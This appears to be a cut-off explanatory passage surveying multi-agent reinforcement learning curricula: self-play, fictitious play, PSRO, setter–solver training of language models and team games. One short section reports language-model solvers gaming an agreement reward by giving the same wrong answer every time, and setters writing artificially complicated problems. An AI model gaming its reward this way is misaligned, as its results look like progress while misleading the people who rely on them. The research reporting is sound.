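The original evidence is limited to two small grid worlds that the researchers designed around the obstacles they wanted to study. In Clamity, they compared the algorithm with one curiosity method, and in Allelopathy, they mainly compared versions of their own set-up. The step size differed by a factor of 1,000 between the two versions of Allelopathy, so the method may need careful tuning. No other group seems to have published a rerun of the algorithm, and later work has mostly borrowed its ideas.

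*Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (Sunehag, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2023) describes some practical drawbacks of Malthusian reinforcement learning. The method needs a game that can take a variable number of players, and in Clamity, it took about 30 players to fill the easy spot. Agents may also learn habits that are useful only when other agents are present. DTE therefore moves the competition inside a single agent with several sub-policies. When one sub-policy acts, the algorithm lowers the value that the others assign to the same states, as if that place were taken. In a maze with three kinds of mushroom, all nine sub-policies of an ordinary agent settled on the second-best kind, while with DTE, five found the best kind.

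Other researchers have changed what makes the population grow. In *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), training starts with a few agents, and the designers double the number at each stage by cloning them, whether or not the agents have prospered. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Pratt, Mazloumi and colleagues, 2025) is closer to Malthus's account of population growth. It simulated more than 60,000 agents that reproduce, mutate and die, with no explicit reward, and long-distance foraging and predation emerged.

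*Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) reports that competition alone can make identical learners specialise. Two specialists in the same niche each get half its value, so the weaker one does better by moving to an empty niche if that niche is worth more than half as much as the shared one.

Allelopathic Harvest, a modified version of Allelopathy for 24 players, first appeared in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020) and is now part of the benchmark *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022). Its berries ripen faster when more of the berries on the map are the same colour. Players differ in which colour they prefer, but they all gain if they agree to plant one colour. The game therefore rewards a shared convention, whereas the original rewarded a division of labour.

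## How do opponents keep training at the right difficulty, and when does progress go in circles?

In Malthusian training, crowding sets the difficulty, but in a two-player game it depends on the opponent's skill. The easiest way to match that skill to the agent's is self-play, in which the agent plays against a copy of itself. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) called this "a perfect curriculum" in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*. But an agent that trains only against its latest copy may start losing to older ones.

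### Why a copy is a good match

The Elo rating system, best known from chess, offers a simple model. The probability that player $v$ beats player $w$ depends only on the difference between their ratings, $f(v)$ and $f(w)$:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (f(v) - f(w))}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If the agent's rating rises slightly, its chance of winning rises by $\alpha P(1-P)$ times that amount. Against a copy of itself, $P$ is 0.5 and the factor is $0.25\alpha$. Against an opponent the agent beats 99% of the time, the factor is $0.0099\alpha$, about 25 times smaller, so an improvement hardly changes the results. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) uses this model to explain why training against a fixed opponent stalls. The formula also implies that an agent learns just as little from an opponent that wins 99% of the games.

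Evenly matched agents can still fail to learn if both are beginners. Bansal and colleagues trained simulated four-legged "ants" and two-legged humanoids at games such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. Two beginners that can't walk are unlikely to score by chance, so they have no rewards to learn from. The researchers therefore began with extra rewards for basic skills such as standing and moving forward, and phased them out, usually over the first 10–15% of training. Agents that kept the extra rewards throughout lost clearly to those that didn't. In sumo, the agents that kept them learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring.

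### How self-play goes in circles

Suppose an agent that always plays rock trains against its latest copy in rock-paper-scissors, and each new version learns the best response to the one before:

| Version | Plays | Against the previous version | Against the version before that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | – | – |
| 2 | Paper | Wins | – |
| 3 | Scissors | Wins | Loses |
| 4 | Rock | Wins | Loses |

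When self-play cycles through three strategies, each version beats the one before it, so the training record looks like steady progress, but version 4 is the same as version 1. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play relies on the game being transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. In a transitive game, a version that beats the latest copy also beats all the earlier ones.

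Forgetting can also make an agent lose to older versions of itself. When a neural network learns something new, it often loses some of its earlier abilities. A chess program might learn to meet a new opening and forget how to meet an old one, although the rules allow it to handle both. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, a perfect memory would not help an agent that always responds to the latest move. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2021) warn in *Diverse Auto-Curriculum is Critical for Successful Real-World Multiagent Learning Systems* that forgetting combined with non-transitive play is worse than non-transitive play alone.

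### Playing against the past

The oldest remedy is fictitious play (1951), in which a player responds to the average of the opponent's past play instead of the latest move. In the example, the agent still answers rock with paper. The history is then half rock and half paper. Against that mix, paper earns 0.5 on average and scissors earns 0, so the agent plays paper again instead of switching immediately to scissors. The agent still cycles through the three moves, but it stays on each one for longer and longer, and the overall proportions of rock, paper and scissors approach one third each.

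*Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (2024) notes that in two-player zero-sum games, these averages provably converge to an equilibrium. The latest strategy may not converge, so a designer has to keep the average. Convergence can also be slow, as the number of rounds can grow exponentially, according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021).

Fictitious self-play applies the idea to learning agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016), the agent uses reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response and learns its average strategy from records of its own play. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes more recent, simpler versions that save past copies of the agent and pick opponents from among them at random, so that the hundredth version plays each of its 99 predecessors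 equally often.

Bansal and colleagues tested how far back to go in simulated sumo, where a wrestler wins by knocking the other over or pushing it out of the ring. They trained four agents for each type of body and then had them wrestle one another at various points in training. The remaining bouts were draws:

| Training opponents | Humanoid: won | Humanoid: lost | Ant: won | Ant: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
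| **Latest version only** | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| **Newest fifth of versions** | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| **Newest half of versions** | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| **All versions** | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Both humanoid and ant agents won least often when they trained only against the latest version of their opponent, but the best range of opponents differed between the two. Bansal and colleagues suggest the difference arises because an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so practice against it is worthless, while an untrained ant is still a decent opponent in a small ring.

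### Choosing the hardest opponents

*MAESTRO* describes the same weakness in general terms, noting that fictitious self-play can waste many games on opponents that are far too weak. Prioritised fictitious self-play, which DeepMind used to train its StarCraft II program AlphaStar, chooses past opponents according to how often the agent beats them. If $x_B$ is the probability that the agent beats opponent $B$, the rule picks $B$ with probability

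$$\frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_{C} f(x_C)}$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates. The function $f$ decides which opponents to favour. One choice is $f(x) = (1-x)^p$, which favours opponents that the agent usually loses to, and does so more strongly when $p$ is larger. With three past opponents and $p = 2$, the rule works like this:

| Agent's win rate | Weight $(1-x)^2$ | Share of games |
|---|---|---|
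| 90% | 0.01 | About 1% |
| 50% | 0.25 | About 23% |
| 10% | 0.81 | About 76% |

Fictitious self-play would give each opponent a third of the games. With $p = 1$, the shares would be about 7%, 33% and 60%.

This choice of $f$ gives up some of the even matching that makes self-play attractive. In the Elo model, an opponent that the agent beats 10% of the time gives a signal only about a third as strong as an equal opponent does. That opponent is still worth playing because it has probably found a weakness that the agent needs to fix. A designer who cared more about even matches could use $f(x) = x(1-x)$, which would give the opponent with a 50% win rate about 58% of the games and the others about 21% each.

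An opponent the agent always beats gets a weight of zero. If the agent later forgets how to beat that opponent, the rule may not bring it back unless someone measures the win rate again. *MAESTRO* avoids this by guaranteeing every past opponent a minimum share of the games. It also chooses the opponent and the environment together, because an opponent that attacks head-on may be dangerous in an open field but harmless in a maze.

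### Policy-space response oracles

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced a more general algorithm, policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. An "oracle" here is any method that finds an approximate best response. For two players, the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Start with one policy for each player, usually one that acts at random.
2. Play the saved policies against one another and record the average results in a payoff table.
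3. Give each saved policy a probability, for instance by working out an equilibrium of the table.
4. Train a new policy against opponents drawn with those probabilities. The opponents do not learn during this step, so an ordinary single-agent method will do.
5. Add the new policy to the saved ones and return to step 2.

Suppose PSRO starts with rock in rock-paper-scissors and uses the equilibrium in step 3. The best response to rock is paper, so PSRO adds paper to the table. The equilibrium for rock and paper is to play only paper, so the next policy is scissors. The table now has all three moves, and its equilibrium plays each with probability one third. No policy can earn more than 0 against that mixture, so the search ends. Plain self-play would have gone back to rock at this point.

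The other methods differ mainly in step 3. Giving all the probability to the newest policy turns PSRO into repeated best response to the latest version, while giving all the saved policies equal probability turns it into a form of fictitious self-play. PSRO's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Each new policy needs its own training run, and a table for 100 policies has 4,950 different pairings to play out.

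### What counts as a diverse population

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each agent has a rating, and the result is the difference between the two ratings. In the cyclic part, every agent's wins against some opponents are balanced by losses to others. If the cyclic part is large, asking which agent is best makes little sense, so Balduzzi and colleagues measure the strength of a whole population.

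They also define "effective diversity", which ignores differences that do not affect results:

$$d = \sum_{i,j} p_i \, p_j \max(\phi_{ij}, 0)$$

Here $\phi_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s payoff against agent $j$, and $p_i$ is $i$'s probability in the population's equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors has three winning pairs, and each contributes $1 \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{3}$, so $d$ is one third. Adding another scissors player leaves $d$ unchanged. If one agent beats all the rest, $d$ is 0, even if the others play very differently from one another.

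Balduzzi and colleagues use this measure because PSRO can stop too soon when it trains against the equilibrium. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had weak and strong versions of each move, and weak paper beat weak rock only slightly more than half the time. The three weak moves balance one another, so no new policy can do better than break even against an equal mixture of them. PSRO would then never find strong paper, which would be much better against someone who always plays rock.

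Their solution is to train each agent in the equilibrium only against agents that it beats or ties with. Rock then practises against scissors and becomes a stronger rock. If rock trained against paper to fix its weakness, it would become more like scissors, and the population would become less varied.

The researchers tried this on two games, one of which was Colonel Blotto. Each player divides ten coins among three areas, the player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins the most areas wins the game. The new method did best, and the final agent from self-play did worst. But in Blotto, the full set of agents that self-play had produced did slightly better than the populations trained against the equilibrium or against equal proportions. So in that game, keeping old agents may matter more than choosing cleverly among them.

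Blotto may also exaggerate the problem. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) describes a pattern in games people play for fun, and Blotto is one of the exceptions. The paper pictures such a game as a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, because there are few ways to lose to everyone, and widest at fairly low levels of skill. It narrows again towards the best play, where style matters less. In Blotto, the top keeps widening, because better players have to mix more and more strategies.

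Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies in the wide part. In their proof, each player uses its early stones to encode an identifying number, reads the opponent's number, and then wins or loses according to a table agreed in advance. Real players wouldn't use these strategies, but the proof shows that an agent can't guard against every cycle by remembering every strategy.

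Czarnecki and colleagues sort strategies into layers. The top layer contains the strategies used in the equilibrium of the whole game, the next contains those used in the equilibrium of the game that remains once the top layer is removed, and so on. They prove that if a population contains every strategy in some layer, any new strategy that beats the whole population must belong to a higher layer. The population therefore has to cover the styles at its current level but not those below it, and fewer are needed as the agents improve. An agent that starts by imitating good human players begins at a higher layer, where there are fewer styles to cover, so it needs fewer opponents.

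To test this, the researchers collected about 1,000 agents for each game and repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a population with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations went in circles, but populations above a critical size reached the best strategies in almost every game that people play. No population size was enough in a purely cyclic game, while a purely transitive game needed only one agent. The critical size is hard to know in advance because calculating it exactly would require searching the whole game. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) used records of human games from two chess websites and found the same spinning-top shape. In that study, training converged as long as the population started with at least 50 strategies.

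A large population is not necessarily diverse. Yang and colleagues note that continual learning guarantees only that opponents differ, and that a football agent can still go in circles if they are not diverse. Sometimes a little variety is enough to improve training. Bansal and colleagues trained three sumo humanoids as a pool, starting from different random policies, and the best of them did significantly better than the best of three trained separately. Pool training made little difference for ants, perhaps because separately trained ants behaved similarly.

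*Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) observes that researchers have no consistent definition of diversity. Most of the proposed definitions also concern opponents. Effective diversity adds up wins, so it can't be applied directly to a common-payoff game, where no player beats another. Yang and colleagues list curricula for games that are not zero-sum as an open problem and give driving as an example, since drivers have more reason to cooperate than to compete.

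### One copy sets the problems, another solves them

Since 2025, researchers have used a similar loop to train language models on mathematics and programming. One copy of a model, the setter, writes problems, and another, the solver, tries to answer them. As the solver improves, the setter has to find harder problems. Two early systems, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, used no human-written tasks, and a later one, Agent0, extended the method to tool use. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes this loop as the closest existing training method to an autonomous curriculum.

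The rules of a board game determine who has won, but Absolute Zero and R-Zero need another way to judge whether an answer is right. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) explains that Absolute Zero uses programming tasks and runs the code to check the answers, while R-Zero has the solver answer each question several times and treats the most common answer as correct.

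Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, give R-Zero's reward for the setter. If a fraction $\hat{p}$ of the solver's answers agree with the most common one, the reward is

$$1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

less a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Before the penalty, a question on which five out of ten answers agree earns 1, one on which eight agree earns 0.4, and one on which all ten agree earns nothing. The setter therefore aims for problems that the solver gets right about half the time, much as a copy in a board game wins about half the time. But $\hat{p}$ measures agreement, not correctness, so a confusing question could earn as much as a hard one.

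*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that the setter's questions soon stop becoming more varied, at about the time the solver stops improving. It attributes this to a difference between games and language, since a setter can earn its reward without learning what makes a question hard. Its remedy is to block randomly chosen parts of the setter's vocabulary.

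### When the loops collapse

Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on the small model Qwen3-4B. Accuracy on separate test problems peaked in round 4 and was falling from round 9. Four common warning signs, including two measures of how varied the text was, gave no clear signal. The researchers therefore trained a small language model on each round's problems and answers and measured how much worse it predicted the next round's text. This difference had fallen to zero by round 3, one round before the peak, so they propose stopping training when it stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row.

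Their measure compares each round only with the one before, so if the setter moved from algebra to geometry and back, the return to algebra could look new. Judging an agent only by its results against its latest copy is the same mistake.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, looked for the cause of collapse. Their solver had to predict what a Python program would print. A filter ran each program twice and admitted it to the training set only if it worked and gave the same output both times. The researchers switched the filter on and off and varied the rewards. They also repeated the experiment with a simple invented language in which a valid expression always gives exactly one whole number. These are the final accuracies:

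| Solver's reward | Python, filter on | Python, filter off | Simple language, filter on | Simple language, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **For correct answers** | 0.71 | 0.002–0.006 | 0.61 | 0.50–0.58 |
| **For agreement among its own answers** | 0.67 | 0.002–0.007 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.18–0.38 |

Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the simple language. A solver rewarded for agreement can get the maximum reward by giving the same wrong answer every time, and without the filter it learned to do so within about 200 steps. Solvers rewarded for correct answers failed in Python because the training set filled up with programs whose output varied from run to run, so no single answer was reliably correct.

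Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. The evidence is strong in Python, but in the simple language, solvers rewarded for correct answers stayed near their starting level without a filter. The filter also requires running the programs, so even the solver rewarded for agreement benefited from an outside check.

When the filter let through 5% of the bad programs, the solver's agreement began to diverge from its accuracy in training, but test accuracy hardly changed. Test accuracy was still 0.651 when 20% got through, but only 0.004 at 40%. The damage took even longer to show up in an average over several kinds of test.

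Chen and colleagues report that, in the papers they surveyed, models improve themselves most when a proof checker judges the results, less when tests or another model judge them, and least when a model relies on its own confidence. They present this pattern as an observation, not a measured law.

But even a perfect check on the answers doesn't guarantee progress. In Pu and colleagues' experiment with a strict filter, fewer than 1% of the setter's late proposals entered the training set, and learning stalled. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), Bailey, Wen and colleagues found a similar plateau in theorem proving, where the program Lean verifies every proof. Over long runs, the setter learned to write artificially complicated problems that did not help the solver. They gave the same model a third role as a guide, which scores each problem on how natural it is and how relevant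 it is to theorems still unsolved. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model given four attempts at each.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, study when such a loop can keep growing. They model theorems as points in a network and prove that, if the network is well connected, the number of proved theorems grows exponentially even if the setter only moves at random between neighbouring theorems. To prevent artificial complexity, they propose a diversity measure based on how similar neighbouring theorems are, and a setter that chooses theorems to increase it.

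## Does competition between teams teach cooperation within them?

An agent on a team has to work with its team-mates as well as beat its opponents. If both teams keep learning, each has to solve harder teamwork problems to counter the other's new tactics, so competition might teach cooperation. The best evidence comes from experiments with hide-and-seek, simulated football and Capture the Flag, but in all of them the designers had already given team-mates a reason to cooperate.

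### Six stages of hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which one to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated physical world. The play area contained walls, rooms, two ramps and three to nine boxes, all in random positions. Agents could move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

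Each game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 40% of them, the seekers could not move and no agent received any reward, so the hiders had time to prepare. After that, every hider received a reward of 1 at each step if all the hiders were out of sight, and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents received a penalty for straying too far from the play area, but no reward for using boxes or ramps.

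The agents trained by self-play and went through six stages:

| Stage | What the agents learned | Episodes so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Running and chasing** | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From the start |
| **Fort building** | Hiders lock boxes together, or against walls, to make a shelter | About 25 million |
| **Ramp use** | Seekers push a ramp to the shelter and jump in | About 100 million |
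| **Ramp defence** | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there | About 110 million |
| **Box surfing** | Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
| **Surf defence** | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later |

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. Box surfing was possible because a quirk in the simulation let an agent stand on a box, hold it, and push itself along, moving the box too.

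In a test of scale, this autocurriculum took 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours to reach ramp defence with the standard set-up. Each policy update used 64,000 short stretches of play. With half that number, the agents needed about as many episodes, but with 16,000 or 8,000 they never reached ramp defence. Training also relied on a second network that predicted each agent's future rewards using information about the whole play area. When the researchers restricted this network's input to what the agent could observe, the agents got no further than ramp use with the same amount of computing.

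### How much of it was teamwork?

The hiders shared the work. When they built a shelter, each often brought its own box. While defending against box surfing, teams of two and three locked 25% and 36% more boxes than a single hider did. These figures are weaker evidence of coordination than they may seem, since two hiders that ignored each other could in principle lock twice as many boxes as one. Per hider, a team of two locked about 63% as many boxes as a lone hider, and a team of three about 45%, perhaps partly because larger teams ran out of boxes to lock.

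A better example comes from a variant in which the seekers earned rewards by collecting food and the hiders lost the same amount. The researchers expected the three hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, two hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers still couldn't move. The third followed at a distance, then brought a box to close the trap without blocking the other two's way out. The hiders had different jobs and had to time them correctly.

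But the six stages did not depend on teamwork. Baker and colleagues also trained agents in games of one against one, with these results:

| Agents on each side | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|
| **1 to 3** | Random | 6 |
| **1** | Random | 6 |
| **1 to 3** | None | 4 |
| **1** | None | 2 |

With walls, a lone hider and a lone seeker went through the whole sequence, so competition between individuals was enough to produce it. Without walls, the games with larger teams got further. This may be because a single hider struggles to build a complete shelter using only boxes. Another possible reason is that varying the team size makes training more diverse, which Baker and colleagues found helpful in general.

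"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" also tested whether the agents had learned anything useful outside hide-and-seek. It compared them on five new tasks with agents trained from scratch and agents first trained on a curiosity bonus. The hide-and-seek agents did better than both on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking four boxes in an order they had to discover, and moving boxes to marked sites. They did slightly worse than the curiosity-trained agents at counting boxes that had moved out of sight. They ended up level with the agents trained from scratch at building a shelter around a cylinder but learned more slowly, although they had practised building shelters most.

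Baker and colleagues say the differences were "not drastic". They suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to reuse easily. In the two building tasks, agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as agents from later stages. All five tasks were for a single agent, so they did not test cooperation. The hiders coped fairly well in teams of four to six, which they had never trained in, but their new team-mates used the same policy as they did.

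### From chasing the ball to passing it

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) followed the development of teamwork more closely in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*. They simulated two-a-side football with round-bodied players that could drive forwards or backwards, turn and jump. Each match ended at the first goal or after 45 seconds.

Players gained reward when their team scored and lost it when their team conceded. Because beginners rarely score, players also earned small rewards when they moved towards the ball and when the ball moved towards the opponents' goal. Rewarding players for moving towards the ball hinders teamwork, because if both team-mates chase it, neither is free to receive a pass.

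Liu and colleagues used match results to correct this. They trained 32 agents and picked four at random for each match, so an agent's team-mates kept changing. From time to time they compared one agent with another. If the first agent's expected win rate against the other was below 47%, it copied the other's policy and some of its settings, including how much weight to give each reward. The copied settings were sometimes changed slightly at random. Over time, the weight on moving towards the ball fell relative to the others.

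Early in training, both agents on a team crowded round the ball, but later they spread out. The overall rate of passing hardly changed, but passes of more than 10 metres became far more common, until they were as frequent as interceptions over the same distance. Agents also seemed to anticipate passes from the wing and turned to receive them.

The researchers tested whether agents took their team-mates into account by changing one piece of information at a time and measuring how much an agent's action probabilities shifted. From about 5 billion training steps onwards, the positions of other players had a growing effect, and a team-mate's position had a larger effect than either opponent's. In another test, a player had the ball with two opponents in front of it and a team-mate to the left or right. After 5 billion steps, the player always tried to dribble through and made at most 31 successful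 passes in 100 trials. After 80 billion steps, it made at least 56 and chose its pass according to where the team-mate was.

This is good evidence that the agents had learned to coordinate. But they had practised only with one another, and the weaker agents had copied the stronger, so we can't tell how they would have played with unfamiliar teammates. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) extended the work to humanoid players. Football was the last of three training stages. The designers used skills from the first two, along with extra rewards, to guide the agents' play, so competition built on abilities the agents already had.

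### Capture the Flag with human team-mates

Capture the Flag is the only one of these games in which the agents also played alongside people. Each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and players can tag opponents to send them back to theirs. The team with the most captures after five minutes wins. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents at DeepMind on a version of this game from *Quake III Arena*. Each agent saw only its own screen, as a human player would. It played about 450,000 games on randomly generated maps, with team-mates and opponents of similar skill from the same group.

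The reward for winning came too rarely for agents to learn from it alone, so each agent also had an internal reward for each of 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the flag or seeing a team-mate capture it. As in the football study, weaker agents copied stronger ones, including their internal rewards, with occasional small changes. Agents at first gave a lot of weight to picking up the flag. Later they reduced that weight and doubled the weight they gave to tagging opponents and preventing captures. About halfway through training, they often followed their team-mates around, but later mostly stopped. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Capture the Flag*, explain this as a shift towards team-mates doing complementary jobs.

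The researchers then held a tournament with 40 people who had played similar games. They mixed people and agents at random, as team-mates and as opponents, without telling the people which players were agents or letting them communicate. Teams of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than teams of two people. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the humans.

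Two professional games testers, who could talk to each other, also played against a pair of agents. On maps that changed every game, the testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%, even after twelve hours of practice. But on a single fixed map, they learned the agents' preferred routes and were winning consistently after six hours. So the agents were very good at handling new maps but may have been poor at changing their habits once an opponent had learned to exploit them.

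### Where did the common interest come from?

In the 2019 manifesto, Leibo and colleagues use insect colonies to illustrate their idea that rivalry between groups aligns the interests of each group's members. Colonies of the same species compete, and a colony is more likely to win if it keeps better order among its workers, for instance by leaving reproduction to a few members.

Competition between teams gives self-interested people or agents a reason to cooperate with their team-mates only if each member's effort makes enough difference to the result. Suppose each member of a team of two receives a reward of 10 if the team wins, and making an effort subtracts 1 from that member's reward. If one member's effort raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, it adds 2 to that member's expected reward, so the member will make it. If the effort raises the chance by only 8 points, it adds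 0.8 to each member's expected reward, or 1.6 for the pair. The team still gains more than the 1 subtracted, but each member does better by leaving the effort to the other.

Leibo and colleagues say it is an open question whether competition at a higher level aligns the interests of individuals at a lower level. They also ask what happens when individuals can leave their team for a more successful one.

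The game experiments do not settle these questions, because the designers aligned the team-mates' interests before training began. In hide-and-seek, all the hiders received the same reward, and all were penalized equally if the seekers saw any one of them. If each had been rewarded only for staying hidden itself, a hider might have shut itself in a shelter and left its team-mate outside, which would have gained it nothing under the actual rules.

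The agents in Capture the Flag had internal rewards, but the designers chose the starting values so that a team-mate's capture always counted as good and an opponent's as bad. Later changes raised or lowered a value by 20%, which cannot change its sign, so an agent could come to value its team-mate's success more or less but could not come to prefer its team-mate's failure.

Football comes closest to the process the manifesto describes. Agents started with a private reward that worked against the team, and selection by match results reduced its influence. But the researchers had added that reward as a training aid, and they had also chosen to select for winning. The agents had no lasting private interest to give up for the team, so, in the first section's terms, they learned to coordinate but had no chance to learn restraint in a social dilemma.

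### Did the opponents make a difference?

A shared reward might be enough to teach teamwork even without a rival team. Jaderberg and colleagues have some evidence on this, because they also tested their agents on a game called "fetch", which is Capture the Flag without opponents. Two copies of the same agent had to collect as many flags as they could. The researchers trained some agents on Capture the Flag and others only on fetch. They also compared their main design, which processes events on a fast and a slow timescale, with a simpler one. These are the average numbers of flags per match:

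| Agent design | Trained on Capture the Flag | Trained only on fetch |
|---|---|---|
| **Two timescales** | 37 | 44 |
| **One timescale** | 23 | 30 |

Competitive training carried over well to fetch, a game with no competition. Competitively trained agents with the main design collected 84% as many flags as agents that had practised fetch, and far more than the game's scripted bots, which collected 14. But agents that had never met an opponent did even better, so this kind of teamwork did not require competition. The agents' design also mattered more than which game they trained on. The researchers gave no score for an agent playing fetch alone, so it is hard to say how much of the total came from cooperation and how much from each agent's skill at finding its way around.

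A comparison of two simpler agents hints that the choice of partners matters. Both used the game's standard points as their reward, but the one trained only with copies of itself collected 9 flags, while the one trained in a varied group collected 14. The group training also tuned the learning settings automatically, so the partners may not explain the whole difference.

A more recent experiment suggests that a learning opponent can matter a great deal. Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, trained four defenders against an attacker that designs enemy units and sends them down a board with ten lanes. The defenders move sideways along the bottom and shoot. They all lose if one of them dies or if a unit gets past them, so they again share an interest. After 500 episodes, Hill counted how often the defenders spread out over different lanes for at least five steps, and how often three or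 more gathered in one lane for at least two steps:

| Training | Episodes with spreading | Episodes with gathering | Average length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Against a learning attacker** | 92.6% | 81.4% | 83 |
| **Against a random attacker** | 13.2% | 9.3% | 216 |
| **None (both sides random)** | 0.8% | 0.5% | 19 |

The learning attacker often sent units down both sides of the board at once, or put a tough unit in front of a dangerous one. Spreading out is a sensible response to the first tactic, and gathering together is a sensible response to the second. These averages over 100 runs fit the idea that the defenders learned both responses through competition.

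The comparison is not quite fair because Hill measured each group of defenders against the kind of attacker it had trained with. Defenders that faced a random attacker survived much longer and may have had little need for teamwork. A fairer test would put both groups against the same skilled attacker. The counts also record only where the defenders stood, so we can't tell from them whether the defenders were responding to one another or each reacting to the same enemies. Hill describes an arms race in which survival times rise and then dip whenever the attacker finds a new tactic, but the curve in the paper is an illustration, not data from a run.

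### Skill or coordination?

A mixed team of humans and agents may do well because the agent wins the game more or less by itself, in which case the result is not evidence that the agent can coordinate with people. The concern is reasonable because Carroll and colleagues found that agents that worked very well with copies of themselves in Overcooked did worse when paired with people than agents trained with a model of human play.

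The agents in Capture the Flag had individual advantages over humans. They responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for humans, and 80% of their attempts to tag succeeded, compared with 48%. Jaderberg and colleagues later trained agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds. These agents tagged opponents about as often as people did, yet strong human players won only 21% of games against them. Fast reactions therefore don't explain the whole result, but individual skill still could, because an agent with ordinary reactions can be better than a person at finding its way, remembering the map and timing its attacks.

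Jaderberg and colleagues rated each team by adding up its members' Elo ratings, so their model has no term for how well team-mates suit each other. It can still account for a result that they took as a sign of cooperation with unfamiliar partners. People never beat a pair of agents unless they had an agent on their own team, and even then they won only 5% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 19. In the model, replacing that agent with a human as skilled as the first doubles the gap between the teams' ratings. This squares the odds to 1 to 361, a win rate of about 0.3%. Over a limited number of games, we would expect human pairs to win none. The result is therefore consistent with the agent contributing only its individual skill.

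One way to separate skill from coordination is to measure how well each player does alone. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) makes part of this comparison. In a study with 25 people, it compares the scores of human–agent pairs in Overcooked with the average scores of people playing alone and of people paired with an expert. Only one of the four agents did better with people than the expert, who averaged 3.25. This is a demanding standard, but a very capable agent could meet it without any help from its partner, so the comparison also needs the agent's score when it plays alone or with a partner that does nothing.

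For a team game, researchers could first rate every player in matches of one against one, then rate each pair as a unit and subtract:

$$s_{ab} = R_{ab} - (r_a + r_b)$$

Here $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the individual ratings, $R_{ab}$ is the rating the pair earns together, and $s_{ab}$ is the bonus or penalty from playing together. The individual ratings must come from solo matches, because ratings from team games already include a player's general ability to help others.

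Suppose an agent and its usual partner each have a solo rating of 1,600, and together they play like a team rated 3,300, which is 100 more than the sum of their ratings. With a new partner, also rated 1,600, the agent's team plays as if rated 3,150, which is 50 less than the sum. Individual skill is the same in both pairs, so the 150-point difference must come from how well the partners work together. Using equally rated partners is important because a team's strength may not equal the sum of its members' ratings. In hide-and-seek, for example, a third hider added less than the second, which could look like bad teamwork if ratings were simply summed.

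## Why does the case for self-play fail when agents share a goal?

Unlike football and Capture the Flag, Hanabi and Overcooked have no opposing team to test the agents, so an agent that trains on them by self-play meets only a copy of itself, acting as its partner. Self-play has strong theoretical support in chess, Go and two-player poker, but only because those games are zero-sum. In such games, an equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum expected payoff against every opponent, and opponents gain by exposing each other's weaknesses. Neither holds when the players share a payoff. Agents that train on zero-sum games and later have to cooperate face a separate problem, because nothing in their training rewarded them for making both sides better off.

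### The minimax guarantee

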